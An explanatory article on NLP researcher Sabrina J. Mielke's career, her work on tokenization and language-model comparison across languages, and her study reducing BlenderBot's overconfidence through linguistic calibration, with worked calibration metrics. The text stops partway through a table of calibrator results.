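# Sabrina J. Mielke and the linguistic calibration of chatbots

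## Sabrina J. Mielke's career and the problem of overconfident chatbots

Chatbots often give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. When asked whether 1 kg of feathers or 1 kg of stone is heavier, BlenderBot, an English-language chatbot from Facebook AI Research, answered, "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material." The example comes from Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022), *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, a study of how well a chatbot's expressions of confidence or doubt match its accuracy. The answer is amusing to anyone who sees that the two weights are equal, but Mielke and colleagues point out that it becomes a problem when the person asking doesn't know and comes away believing something false.

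Sabrina J. Mielke, the study's lead author, is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field of computer science that deals with human language. She earned her doctorate at Johns Hopkins University and has worked at Genentech, a biotechnology company, since 2024. She, Arthur Szlam, Emily Dinan and Y-Lan Boureau showed that BlenderBot's confident wording was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct, and they built a version whose wording was a better guide. Most of her other research is about how language models divide text into units and how to compare models fairly when they use different units or languages.

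### Education and career

According to her CV, Mielke studied for her computer science degrees at TU Dresden in Germany from October 2012 to July 2017. She wrote both of her theses there under Heiko Vogler, on the formal grammars that programs use to work out the structure of sentences. In the summer of 2016 she interned at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, on a project to translate languages with little training text. She worked partly on how to handle words that were missing from the system's training text, a problem she returned to in her doctoral work.

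She began the doctorate in September 2017 under Jason Eisner and finished it in October 2023 with the thesis "Building and Evaluating Open-Vocabulary Language Models". An open-vocabulary model can give a probability to any string, including words never seen in training.

She did four internships in those years. At Google in 2019, she worked on converting South Asian languages typed in Latin letters into their own scripts. She joined Facebook AI Research in May 2020, full-time until late August and then part-time until mid-November, and the chatbot study came out of that internship. For the study, she developed the scheme for labelling answers by certainty and correctness, collected the data and trained a model to predict wrong answers. In the summer of 2021, she interned part-time at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, where she worked on dividing text into units.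 In the summer of 2022, she interned at Cohere, a developer of language models.

The chatbot paper took a while to reach print. In September 2020 Mielke gave an online talk about fair comparison of language models. In its abstract, *Fair comparisons for generative language models*, she traces the main subject to the morning she read a claim in a paper that comparison with earlier work was impossible, and angrily began a blog post. She also promises a glimpse of "current work-in-progress on metacognition". Metacognition is knowledge about one's own knowledge, which in a chatbot means an estimate of whether an answer is right. A preprint of the chatbot study, *Linguistic calibration through metacognition*, followed in December 2020, and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the final version in 2022.

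After her doctorate, she spent about seven months at AlphaSense, working on a chatbot that answers business questions. Her main task was to link the chatbot's answers to the underlying data so that users could check them. This is another way to address overconfidence, since readers who can look up the evidence depend less on how sure an answer sounds. In June 2024 she moved to Genentech, where she built systems that search tens of millions of scientific publications for use in drug discovery. She has been a senior machine learning scientist there since October 2025 and is responsible for her team's framework for evaluating large models.

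Little of her recent work is public. Her dblp bibliography page, last updated in July 2025, lists no paper later than 2022. Her CV mentions newer preprints under anonymous review, the latest submitted to a 2025 conference, but gives no titles. The newest of the CV's selected blog posts is a programming tutorial from March 2020. As a doctoral student, she taught Johns Hopkins's artificial intelligence course in the autumns of 2020 and 2021 and added lectures on AI ethics, which the course had lacked. The CV lists no paper, talk or post about catastrophic risk from AI or about AI governance.

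### Language models, tokens and surprisal

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each token from the ones before it. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) write in *Between words and characters*, a history of tokenization, that most NLP models operated on whole words until fairly recently. A model limited to whole words has no token for a word that wasn't in its training text. In *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere*, Mielke and Eisner (2018) addressed this problem by joining a word-level model to a second network that works with spellings.

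Surprisal expresses a model's prediction as a quantity of information. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text:

surprisal(text) = −log₂ p(text)

When the logarithm is base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A text to which the model gives probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The less probable the text, the higher its surprisal. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the surprisal of the text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 make a text with probability 1/64 and a surprisal of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

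Researchers often report an average instead of a total. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* defines the usual measure, perplexity, as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. In its worked example, the 2019 model GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44, equivalent to about 4.3 bits per token.

Low surprisal does not reliably indicate that a statement is true, because a model assigns probability to a particular string of words, which is only one way of giving an answer. In a related point about comparing models across languages, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) note that perplexity and similar measures capture information in the technical sense, and that two sentences with the same meaning can still differ in form. "Canberra" and "I'd have to say it's Canberra" give the same answer to a question about Australia's capital, but a model will assign them different probabilities.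 Each probability depends on both how likely the answer is and how common the phrasing is. A false reply in a common conversational style may therefore have a lower surprisal than a true one in an unusual style.

### Confidence in numbers and confidence in words

Probabilistic calibration is agreement between the probabilities a system gives its answers and how often those answers are right. A system that gives each of 200 answers a probability of 70% is well calibrated on those answers if about 140 are correct, and overconfident if only 90 are. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a system that is right one time in twenty can be perfectly calibrated if it gives each answer a probability of 5%.

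The evidence on whether neural networks are well calibrated was mixed when Mielke took up the question. Mielke and colleagues cite a 2005 finding that neural networks were well calibrated on tasks with two possible outcomes, and a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern networks were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match their accuracy. Two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, were well calibrated on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, as long as the test material resembled the training material. T5, a model that generates text, was poorly calibrated when it answered questions. GPT-2 did better, though Mielke and colleagues cite a result in which it was right only 63.1% of the time on the 1% of questions where it was most confident.

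The person in the conversation normally sees only the words, not these numbers. Linguistic confidence is how sure an answer sounds from its wording, such as "Obviously" or "I'm not sure, but". Linguistic calibration is the match between that confidence and the answer's chance of being correct.

A chatbot can be well calibrated in numbers but badly calibrated in words. This happens if it has an excellent internal estimate of its own accuracy but has been trained to phrase every reply as flat fact, so the user gets no benefit from the estimate. When a chatbot's replies don't reflect its likely errors, Mielke and her co-authors ask whether nothing inside the system predicts those errors, or whether the system has the information but the replies don't express it. The first problem would require more knowledge or better training, while changing the wording might be enough to fix the second.

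Words are also less precise than numbers. "I'm not sure, but" might suit a 10% or a 40% chance of being right, and people will read it differently. Researchers studying linguistic calibration have to sort answers into a few broad levels of confidence, and they need human judges to decide which level a sentence belongs to.

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people, too, are more confident in their answers to general-knowledge questions than their results justify. A chatbot that learned from human conversation therefore had examples that were not very good to copy, although that alone hardly explains its overconfidence.

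### Truthfulness about what one knows

Mielke and her co-authors treat overconfidence as a matter of truthfulness rather than style, an idea they take from the philosopher Paul Grice. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Grice argued that conversation works because speakers expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should try to make true contributions, which means not saying what they believe is false or what they lack adequate evidence for. Mielke and her colleagues apply this maxim "on a metacognitive level, i.e., being truthful about what one knows."

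On this view, an answer conveys both a claim about the world and how far to rely on that claim. BlenderBot's reply about the feathers is wrong on both counts. If it had replied "I'm not sure, but I'd guess feathers", the claim about weight would still have been false, but the listener would have known it might be wrong.

Grice was writing about people, who have beliefs and intentions, and one may doubt that a chatbot has either. The paper's version of the maxim does not require them. If an accurate predictor of correctness can be trained from what is available to the model (the words of the question and the model's internal representations), then the model's replies should convey that prediction. An experiment can check whether this condition holds. The paper puts the word "know" in quotation marks when discussing whether chatbots know what they do not know.

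There were other ways to act on such a prediction. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues trained question-answering systems to decline questions they were likely to get wrong. This prevents some errors but also withholds guesses that a person might find useful. Mielke's group instead kept the answer and changed how sure it sounded. Another option is to attach a general warning to the product, but Mielke's group objected that people overlook or forget such warnings, whereas a doubt expressed in the answer appears with the claim it qualifies.

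Better accuracy would reduce the problem but not remove it. Some questions have no known answer, and others depend on facts about the user's situation that a chatbot cannot access. Even a system that never made an avoidable mistake would need a way to express uncertainty about those questions.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of probabilistic calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It requires a probability for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was correct. The method is to sort the answers into groups by predicted probability, find the gap in each group between the prediction and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

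ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |observed accuracy − predicted accuracy|

A score of zero is perfect. Suppose a system predicts a 5% chance of being correct for each of 900 answers, and 40 of them (about 4.4%) are correct. For another 100 answers it predicts 45%, and 35 of them (35%) are correct.

| Group | Share of total | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
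| 900 answers | 0.9 | 5% | 4.4% | 0.6 points | 0.005 |
| 100 answers | 0.1 | 45% | 35% | 10 points | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.015, an average gap of one and a half percentage points.

That looks excellent, but it partly hides the answers a user should worry about most. In the smaller group, the system's confidence exceeds its accuracy by ten points, but this has little effect on the average because the group is only a tenth of the total. Researchers therefore often also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which here is 0.10. The vertical bars in the formula also discard the sign of each gap, so an underconfident system can get the same score as an overconfident one.

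A system can also have a low ECE without being able to tell good answers from bad. In the example, 75 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so a system that predicted 7.5% for every answer would have an ECE of zero, but it would not help anyone decide which answers to believe. Similarly, a chatbot that was usually wrong and began every reply with "I'm not sure, but" would not be overconfident, but its hedging would not show which of its answers were more likely to be right.

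ECE cannot be computed from wording alone, because a word like "Obviously" does not state a probability. A more direct way to test wording is to collect the answers that human judges rate as confident and count how many are correct.

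## Her Johns Hopkins research on words, characters and languages, 2018 to 2023

Before the chatbot study, Mielke worked on how to compare language models that divide text into different tokens. The usual score, perplexity per token, can mislead. Suppose two models each give a sentence a surprisal of 100 bits. One divides the sentence into 20 tokens, averaging 5 bits each, and the other divides it into 25, averaging 4 bits each. Their perplexities are 2⁵ = 32 and 2⁴ = 16, so the model with more tokens looks twice as good, although both predict the sentence equally well.

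In an April 2019 blog post, Mielke wrote that perplexities are comparable across different ways of splitting a text "as long as you have equal denominators and the same support".

The denominator is the number that divides the total surprisal. If the sentence has 80 characters and each model's total surprisal is 100 bits, both models score 100/80 = 1.25 bits per character, and the false difference disappears. Dividing by words or bytes would also work, as long as the count is the same for both models.

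A model's support is the set of texts to which it can give a probability. A model with a fixed list of words replaces any word not on the list with a single "unknown" symbol. If "exoskeleton" is not on the list, the model might give that symbol a probability of 1/16, which is equivalent to 4 bits. An open-vocabulary model must also predict the spelling, and if that takes another 10 bits, its total is 14. The fixed-list model scores better only because its task is easier. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues wrote in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018) that replacing more words with the unknown symbol improves perplexity artificially and makes the model less useful.

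Small violations of the rule are easy to miss. Some tokenizers merge different kinds of space, so one processed text can correspond to several originals, which inflates its probability. A word can also be split into tokens in several ways, and researchers normally count the probability of only one split, so the surprisal they report is slightly too high. Mielke and Eisner note that an exact figure would require summing over all the splits, which is not feasible with a neural network.

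### Spelling each word once

Mielke and Eisner designed the model in *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* to treat words as units while still having the full support that a fair comparison needs. It consists of two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The first predicts the next word in a sentence and represents each word in its vocabulary by an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used. The second, the speller, predicts a word's letters from its embedding.

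The speller has to spell each vocabulary word only once, however often the word occurs. In running text, the model copies, or "summons", the stored spelling. A speller that learned from running text would mostly learn to spell words like "the", and the most common words are not typical of the rest. In a standard English corpus, "th" is the most frequent pair of letters when every occurrence of a word is counted, but only the 156th when each distinct word is counted once. With a word list, "deforestation" has as much influence as "the", so the speller can better predict what a new word might look like.

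When the first network predicts an unknown word, there is no embedding to give the speller, so Mielke and Eisner used the network's hidden state instead. The network gives higher probability to words whose embeddings align with its hidden state, which makes that state a reasonable substitute for the embedding of the best-fitting word. Where a verb would fit the context, the speller gives "caged" a higher probability than the unpronounceable "xsmfk", and also a higher one than the adjective "furry", because it has learned from verbs such as "chased" that an -ed ending is likely.

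They compared the model with two simpler baselines on WikiText-2, a collection of more than two million words and punctuation marks from English Wikipedia. One baseline predicted single characters. The other used byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. BPE splits "exoskeleton" into "ex", "os", "kel" and "eton". The table gives bits per character, where lower is better. The breakdown by word frequency comes from the development data, a separate portion used for tuning.

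| Model | Test data, all words | Words never seen in training | Words seen 1 to 99 times | Words seen 100 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.455 | 4.00 | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| Subword baseline (BPE) | 1.468 | 4.01 | 1.70 | 1.08 |
| Character baseline | 1.775 | 3.89 | 2.08 | 1.38 |

The full model beat the previous best result, 1.500 bits per character, but its lead over the subword baseline was less than 1%. That lead came from rare but known words, whose spellings the full model had stored. On unknown words the two were almost level, and the character baseline did best. Context did help the full model with unknown words. When Mielke and Eisner withheld it from the speller, the loss on those words rose from 4.00 to 4.13 bits per character.

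In other languages, the subword baseline often did better. On a Wikipedia corpus in seven languages, it beat the full model on Czech (1.856 against 1.928), Finnish (1.652 against 1.751) and Russian (1.598 against 1.709), and by a smaller margin on German. The two were about equal on English, French and Spanish. Mielke and Eisner had tuned the full model on English and used a vocabulary of 60,000 words for every language, which was nearly two-thirds of the distinct words in the English training text but little more than a third of those in the Russian. The full model did worse on the four languages with the most distinct words. BPE can build many forms of a word from the same few pieces, whereas a word-level model needs a separate entry for each form.

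Mielke and Eisner had included BPE as a baseline and were surprised by how well it performed. BPE has since become the usual choice. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek v3 among the models that use it.

### Are some languages harder to model?

The losses on Czech, Finnish and Russian bear on another question Mielke was studying at the time, whether language models work equally well in every language. Bits per character are harder to compare across languages, because a character carries different amounts of information in different writing systems. The word for a coup is "puč" in Czech and "Putsch" in German. If a model needs 12 bits to encode each word, it scores 4 bits per character on the Czech word and only 2 on the German one.

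Cotterell and colleagues therefore used translations of the same sentences and divided each language's surprisal by the number of characters in the English version. This reversed some rankings. French looked easier than English when each was measured by its own characters, at 0.78 bits per character against 0.85. Per English character, French rose to 0.92 and English had the lowest score.

Their texts came from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, in 21 languages. They measured each language's inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark things like tense, number and case, by counting the categories it distinguishes. English had 6 and Finnish 198. Languages with more categories tended to be harder to predict, with a rank correlation of 0.59. When they replaced every word with its dictionary form (lemmatization), the correlation fell to −0.13, which was not statistically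 significant. Finnish, which had been harder to predict than English, became slightly easier.

Mielke and her coauthors concluded that inflection was the main cause of the differences. The experiment could not show whether Finnish endings carry extra information or whether the models failed to predict endings that were predictable in principle. Lemmatization also deletes more from a heavily inflected language than from English, so the gap would be expected to narrow somewhat.

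A year later, the same group and Kyle Gorman revised the claim. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bibles in 62 languages, which brought the total to 69 languages. Many translations lacked some verses, so adding up the surprisal for each language would have been unfair to any language that happened to have the harder verses. They used a statistical model instead:

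surprisal of sentence i in language j = nᵢ × exp(dⱼ) × exp(noise)

Here nᵢ is the amount of information in sentence i, whatever the language, and dⱼ is the difficulty of language j, which is the same for all its sentences. The noise covers everything particular to one translation of one sentence, such as a wordy phrase. Because exp(0.05) is about 1.05, a sentence that takes 100 bits in a language with d = 0 would take about 105 in one with d = 0.05, before noise. The version they used in most of their experiments also assumed proportionally less noise in longer sentences, where the translator's chance choices tend to average out.

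The 2018 correlation between inflection and difficulty did not reappear on the Europarl languages, where it was about 0.1 and not significant. Finnish, an outlier in 2018, had become much easier for the newer and better-tuned models, and Mielke and colleagues suspected that such outliers had produced the original correlation. On the Bibles, the best predictor of difficulty for subword models was vocabulary size, the number of distinct words in the training text. For character models, the length of the text in characters predicted difficulty instead. German was the hardest language for both kinds of model, but nearly every other language changed rank between them, so the scores depend on the model as well as the language.

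When they revised the 2018 claim, Mielke and colleagues retested inflection only on the original 21 languages, because they had no inflection counts for many of the Bible languages. Neither inflection nor vocabulary size reached significance on those 21. The two measures were strongly correlated (0.69), as expected, since a language with more endings has more distinct words. Mielke and colleagues acknowledged that the claim "may very well hold true after all".

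They also tested a common belief that translated text is easier to predict than text written in the original language. At first, original sentences seemed about 3% harder, but the models had learned mostly from translations, which gave translated sentences an advantage. When they trained models on equal amounts of both, the difference practically disappeared.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) criticize the method in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. They accept Mielke's rule for different splits of the same text but object to comparisons between languages, even with parallel translations. Because surprisal depends on phrasing, a translator's choice between "Do you know how to play chess" and "Can you play chess" can decide whether English or Spanish looks easier. In the 2019 study, difficulty scores had a standard deviation of 0.076 across all the Bibles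 and about 0.05 across 11 German Bibles. By that measure, differences between translations account for a little over 40% of the variance, too much to ignore when two languages have similar scores.

Recent studies have not settled whether inflection matters. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, finds it a much weaker predictor once researchers control for tokenization or for how much data the model has effectively seen. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a similar pattern when models had to inflect unfamiliar words, and attributes it mainly to the amount of training data. Poelman and colleagues are less willing to dismiss inflection. They re-examined a 2025 study by Arnett and Bergen that attributed the gap between two groups of languages to the size of their training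 data, and found that only three languages appeared in all three of its tests. They also counted how many different tokens can follow a given token within a word. The average was about 2 in English and 7 in Finnish, which might explain why Finnish is harder to predict, but they did not test this against model scores.

Much of the disagreement is about what to hold constant. Inflection multiplies word forms, which means a larger vocabulary, fewer examples of each form and more pieces per word. A study that controls for all of these may find little remaining effect of inflection, even if inflection caused those differences. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) makes the related point that the properties of a tokenization are closely tied to word structure.

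### Tables of word forms

The inflection counts in the 2018 study came from UniMorph, a database of word forms in many languages. *UniMorph 2.0* (Kirov, Cotterell and colleagues, 2018), which Mielke co-wrote, describes it as a collaborative project based at Johns Hopkins. Each entry links a dictionary form, or lemma, to one of its inflected forms and a set of tags. The English form "drinks", for instance, has the tags V;PRS;3;SG, for a third-person singular present-tense verb. The tags are the same for every language, so a researcher can count or compare categories across languages.

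SIGMORPHON, a group of researchers who use computers to study word structure and sound, has used these tables for a series of competitions. A system receives a lemma and tags and must produce the right form. In a Spanish example from *CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2017 Shared Task* (2017), the lemma is "afrontar" (to face) and the tags specify the first person plural of the imperfect past, so the correct answer is "afrontábamos" (we were facing).

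Neural networks generally performed best by 2020, but *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (2020), which covered 90 languages, found that hand-written grammars and other non-neural systems matched or beat them on some languages, especially where there was very little data. *SIGMORPHON 2021 Shared Task on Morphological Reinflection* (Pimentel, Ryskina and colleagues, 2021) reported that performance fell sharply on lemmas absent from the training data. Inflecting a verb is easier for a system already trained on other forms of it, so a high score on familiar verbs may overstate how well the system has learned the rules.

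In *UniMorph 4.0*, Batsuren, Goldman and colleagues (2022) expanded the database to 182 languages, 122 million inflected forms and 769,000 derivations, which are new words made from existing ones. They added 67 languages, 30 of them endangered. Some, such as Aymara, also appear in Mielke's Bible collection, which should make it easier to run the inflection test that she and her colleagues could not run in 2019.

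Mielke was one of many contributors to this work. *UniMorph 4.0* has more than 90 authors. Her CV lists her as a co-organizer of the SIGMORPHON competitions from 2018 to 2021.

### Is there a best unit of text?

By 2021, Mielke had worked with words, characters and subwords, and each had performed best in some setting. In *Between words and characters*, a survey from that year, she and ten co-authors asked whether one unit could replace the rest. The survey came out of the tokenization working group of BigScience, an international collaboration that later built BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. Mielke is one of BLOOM's 390 authors.

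Mielke and colleagues concluded that no single unit of text is best for every purpose, and that probably none ever will be. Words are easy to interpret, but a fixed list always leaves some out, and Chinese and Japanese do not mark word boundaries with spaces. Subwords avoid the problem of unknown words, but someone has to choose how many to create, and the best number varies with the language, the task and the amount of data. Models that use characters avoid this choice and handle some kinds of misspelling better, but they run slower because their sequences are much longer.

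In 2018, Mielke and Eisner wrote that purely character-level modelling was "not appropriate for language". The survey reports contrary evidence from 2019, when Al-Rfou and colleagues showed that a 64-layer character-level model could greatly outperform earlier subword and mixed models. The character baseline in *Spell Once* therefore scored poorly at least as much because of the networks of the time as because of any fault in characters as a unit.

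Bytes were the strongest candidate for a universal unit, because a few hundred byte values can represent any script. Mielke and her co-authors argued that bytes are one more fixed tokenization, which a standards body designed without linguistic aims, although researchers often described byte-level models as free of tokenization. In UTF-8, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while letters in most other scripts take two or more. A Russian word therefore becomes about twice as many tokens as an English word with the same number of letters, and people who write in other scripts may pay more to use the model.

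Newer designs reduce the computation that long sequences require. In one approach, a small network reads the characters or bytes of each word and condenses them into a single list of numbers. A large network then works on the resulting shorter sequence, and another small network spells out the next word. This removes the fixed vocabulary and weakens the survey's objection about speed, but the large network still works on word-sized units. The division of work resembles the one in *Spell Once*, except that these models spell a word every time they produce it.

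Other researchers have moved towards larger units. *Between Language and Models* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, introduces "superword" tokens that can span several words. In a phrase such as "in the long run", the last word is almost certain to follow the others, so predicting it separately wastes a step. In its experiments, models trained with superwords did better on practical tasks than those trained with ordinary subwords and were much more efficient to run.

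Progress in both directions fits the survey's view that the choice involves trade-offs, but it does not prove that a single best unit will never emerge. Such a unit would be hard to recognize because, as *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* notes, researchers have no agreed standard for judging tokenizers. They use simple counts, such as pieces per word, or train a whole model with each tokenizer.

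## The chatbot calibration study, 2020 to 2022

The chatbot study compared how sure a model sounds with how often it is right, whereas Mielke's work on tokens and languages measured how well a model predicts text.

### Asking a chatbot trivia questions

Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) had introduced BlenderBot in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. They trained it on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit discussions, then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller set of examples to show personality, knowledge and empathy. Mielke and colleagues used the version with 2.7 billion parameters because people had rated it the most engaging. It was not built for accuracy, and Roller and colleagues admitted that it was fairly easy to lead their models into factual errors. They thought their own tests had shown few errors because the conversations began with "Hi!" and rarely got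 past small talk.

The questions came from TriviaQA, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They designed it as a reading test, with about 95,000 questions and documents to search for the answers. Mielke and her co-authors removed the documents, so BlenderBot had to answer from what it had learned in training. They kept the list of accepted answers to each question for marking.

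Three people labelled each reply in the test data for correctness and linguistic confidence. The confidence labels were DK for a reply that admits ignorance, LO for an unsure answer and HI for a confident one, with a separate label for off-topic replies. The annotators used four grades of correctness, which the researchers later reduced to right and wrong.

DK and LO were hard to tell apart because many replies admitted ignorance and then made a claim anyway, in the form "I don't know, but I know that…". BlenderBot wrote such replies because its settings required at least 20 tokens, which ruled out a plain "I don't know". Roller and colleagues had chosen that minimum after raters preferred the longer replies to unrestricted ones by 83% to 17%.

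On a separate set of 2,000 replies, all three annotators gave the same confidence label to only 43.6%. At least two agreed on 97.6%, but three people choosing at random among DK, LO and HI would produce a matching pair 78% of the time. All three agreed on correctness for 94.35% of replies, but agreement is easier when nearly every answer is wrong. The researchers used the majority label and dropped replies that had no majority on correctness.

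Some of the labels were still doubtful. When asked for the name of a tool used to sharpen a knife, BlenderBot answered that it is called a whetstone. The accepted answer was "steel", and two of the three annotators marked the reply wrong. All three labelled the reply unsure, though it expressed no doubt.

BlenderBot answered 4.8% of the test questions correctly. It gave confident answers to about 29% of them, and only about 14% of those answers were right. The published figures imply that about 1.4% of its other replies were right, so a confident reply was roughly ten times as likely to be correct as any other.

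### Predicting which answers are right

The first part of the new system is the calibrator, which estimates the probability that BlenderBot's answer is correct. BlenderBot has an encoder, which reads the question, and a decoder, which writes the reply. The calibrator takes the hidden states of both as input but has no access to the accepted answers.

Mielke and colleagues trained the calibrator on BlenderBot's answers to 50,000 questions. Human labels for that many answers would have been expensive, so a program marked an answer right if it contained any of the accepted answers. On a smaller set that people also judged, they agreed with 85% of the answers the program marked right, and the program marked right 91% of the answers that people considered right.

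The calibrator gave only 28 answers in the whole test set a better than even chance of being correct. The highest estimate, 78%, went to the correct statement that the pancreas produces insulin. It gave 73% to the false claim that Darth Vader's son is Anakin Skywalker, which is Vader's original name. The estimates for the 28 answers averaged 61%, and about half of the answers were correct, but the group is too small to establish that the calibrator was overconfident when it gave high estimates.

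### Changing the wording but not the answer

The second part of the system rewrites BlenderBot's answer to sound as sure as the calibrator's estimate warrants. Mielke and colleagues built this part by fine-tuning BlenderBot in two stages.

In the first stage, they took BlenderBot's replies to 25,000 TriviaQA questions and used a BERT classifier, fine-tuned on 2,000 human-labelled replies, to classify each reply by how confident it sounded. They discarded wrong and off-topic replies, and repeated some of the remaining examples to restore BlenderBot's usual mix of confidence levels. They then added a control token for the reply's confidence level to each question and trained the model to produce the reply. The resulting model answered confidently when given the HI token and with doubt when given LO.

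However, changing the token often changed the answer too, because the model composed a new reply each time. When the researchers requested confident replies to questions that BlenderBot had originally answered correctly, only 56.81% of the new replies were correct. This was a serious problem for the system because the calibrator's estimate applies to the original answer and may not hold for a different one.

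In the second stage, they therefore added the original reply to the model's input, along with a second control token that marked whether the first-stage model's reply had the same content as the original. They treated the content as the same if both replies were right and as different if only one was. If both were wrong, they left the example out, because two wrong replies can give different answers. In use, the system always requests the same content, and with this change 88.46% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers requested confident wording.

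That figure covers only answers that were correct before rewriting. The model also learned what "same content" means only from correct answers, but about 95% of the answers it has to rewrite are wrong, so it may preserve their content less faithfully.

Control over tone was more reliable. People judged 96.27% of replies confident when the researchers requested HI, and about 99% not confident when they requested DK or LO. The fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary conversation, raising perplexity on BlenderBot's original tasks by less than one point.

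The last part is a rule that turns the calibrator's probability into a control token. Mielke and colleagues tried cut-offs in steps of 0.025 on the first 1,000 test questions and kept those that gave the highest share of correct answers among the confident answers. The rule selects HI when the probability is above 0.375 and LO when it is below, and never selects DK. The chatbot can therefore sound confident even when the calibrator's estimated probability that its answer is correct is below 0.5.

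In one of the paper's examples, the question is "What type of animal is a frogmouth?" Frogmouths are nocturnal birds, but BlenderBot replied that they "are a type of amphisbaenia that live in freshwater". Amphisbaenians are burrowing reptiles. The calibrator evidently gave this reply less than a 0.375 chance of being right, so the rule selected LO. The fine-tuned model then received the question, the original reply and the two control tokens, and produced "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish."

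The new reply is less likely to mislead anyone, but it changes the reptile to a fish, even though the system had requested the same content. In a second example, which Mielke and her co-authors also chose to illustrate the improvement, BlenderBot called a garron, a small horse, a type of lizard. The new reply expressed doubt about the lizard but then added without hedging that Garron is also a town in France. A single confidence label for the whole reply cannot capture that difference in confidence.

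### Fewer confident answers, more often right

Mielke and colleagues used 3,793 questions for the final comparison, leaving out the 1,000 used to choose the cut-offs and those without a majority label. People judged the confidence and correctness of every reply. The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, a highly significant difference. Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, which was not a significant change.

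The paper also cross-tabulates the confidence labels before and after, so it is possible to calculate what was lost in the improvement. The table below combines those counts with the percentages. Its last column is for a simpler system with no calibrator that always requests LO.

| | Original BlenderBot | With the calibrator | LO every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 | about 27 |
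| Confident and right | about 145 | 28 | about 6 |
| Confident and wrong | about 917 | 44 | about 21 |
| Share of confident answers that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% | 22.2% |

The system reduced the number of confident wrong answers by about 870 and confident right answers by about 117. Mielke and colleagues call the loss of confident answers a necessary side effect for a chatbot that is so often wrong. The trade is good for somebody who might act on the answers. It matters less in casual chat, where, as they point out, a silly mistake can be harmless or even funny. The control tokens make it easy to switch off the doubt in that setting.

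The 38.9% is also imprecise because only 72 confident answers were left. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 50%, all well above BlenderBot's original 13.7%.

Requesting LO every time shows how much of the gain comes from hedging alone. Only 27 replies still sounded confident, and 22.2% of them were right, already well above the original figure. With the calibrator, 72 replies sounded confident and 38.9% were right, which is more than four times as many right answers. Mielke and colleagues report that the difference between the two percentages is highly significant under a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' results at random. The numbers are small, though, and the difference would not be significant under a simpler test that treats the two sets of replies as independent groups.

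Requesting HI every time unexpectedly raised overall accuracy to 7.7%, significantly better than the original, although only 7.9% of the confident answers were right. This may be because BlenderBot can avoid the question in a hedged reply but has to give an answer in a confident one. When asked how many von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, it originally said it wasn't sure and named a novelist whose book the film was supposedly based on. With HI, it answered eight (the correct number is seven) and listed Johnny Depp among the children.

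### How good was the calibrator?

The paper reports an expected calibration error of 0.018 for the calibrator, which is close to perfect. But always guessing the overall accuracy also scores well. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) criticize this weakness of calibration scores in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, as do Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) in *CALIBER*, a study of confidence in reasoning models.

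For BlenderBot, the constant guess would be 4.8%. Mielke and colleagues sorted predictions into 20 equal ranges and used each range's midpoint as its predicted accuracy. The guess falls in the range from 0 to 5%, whose midpoint is 2.5%, so its ECE would be about 0.023. The more usual method, averaging the predictions in each range, would give an ECE of zero. Either way, an ECE of 0.018 is not evidence that the calibrator can tell right answers from wrong ones.

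Log loss is a better test. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the calibrator gave to the actual outcome, whether the answer was right or wrong, so a useful prediction about an individual answer lowers it. In natural logarithms, the constant guess would score

−(0.048 × ln 0.048 + 0.952 × ln 0.952) ≈ 0.19

The calibrator scored 0.165, about 14% lower, so it predicted something about individual answers, though the improvement is modest. The comparison with LO also supports this. A calibrator that always guessed 4.8% would never reach the 0.375 cut-off, so the system would request LO every time. The increase from about 6 confident right answers to 28 therefore reflects the real calibrator's contribution.

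Mielke and colleagues also trained calibrators on less information, to find out what the predictions depended on. Lower is better in both columns.

| What the calibrator used | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for question and answer | 0.0176 | 0.1650 |
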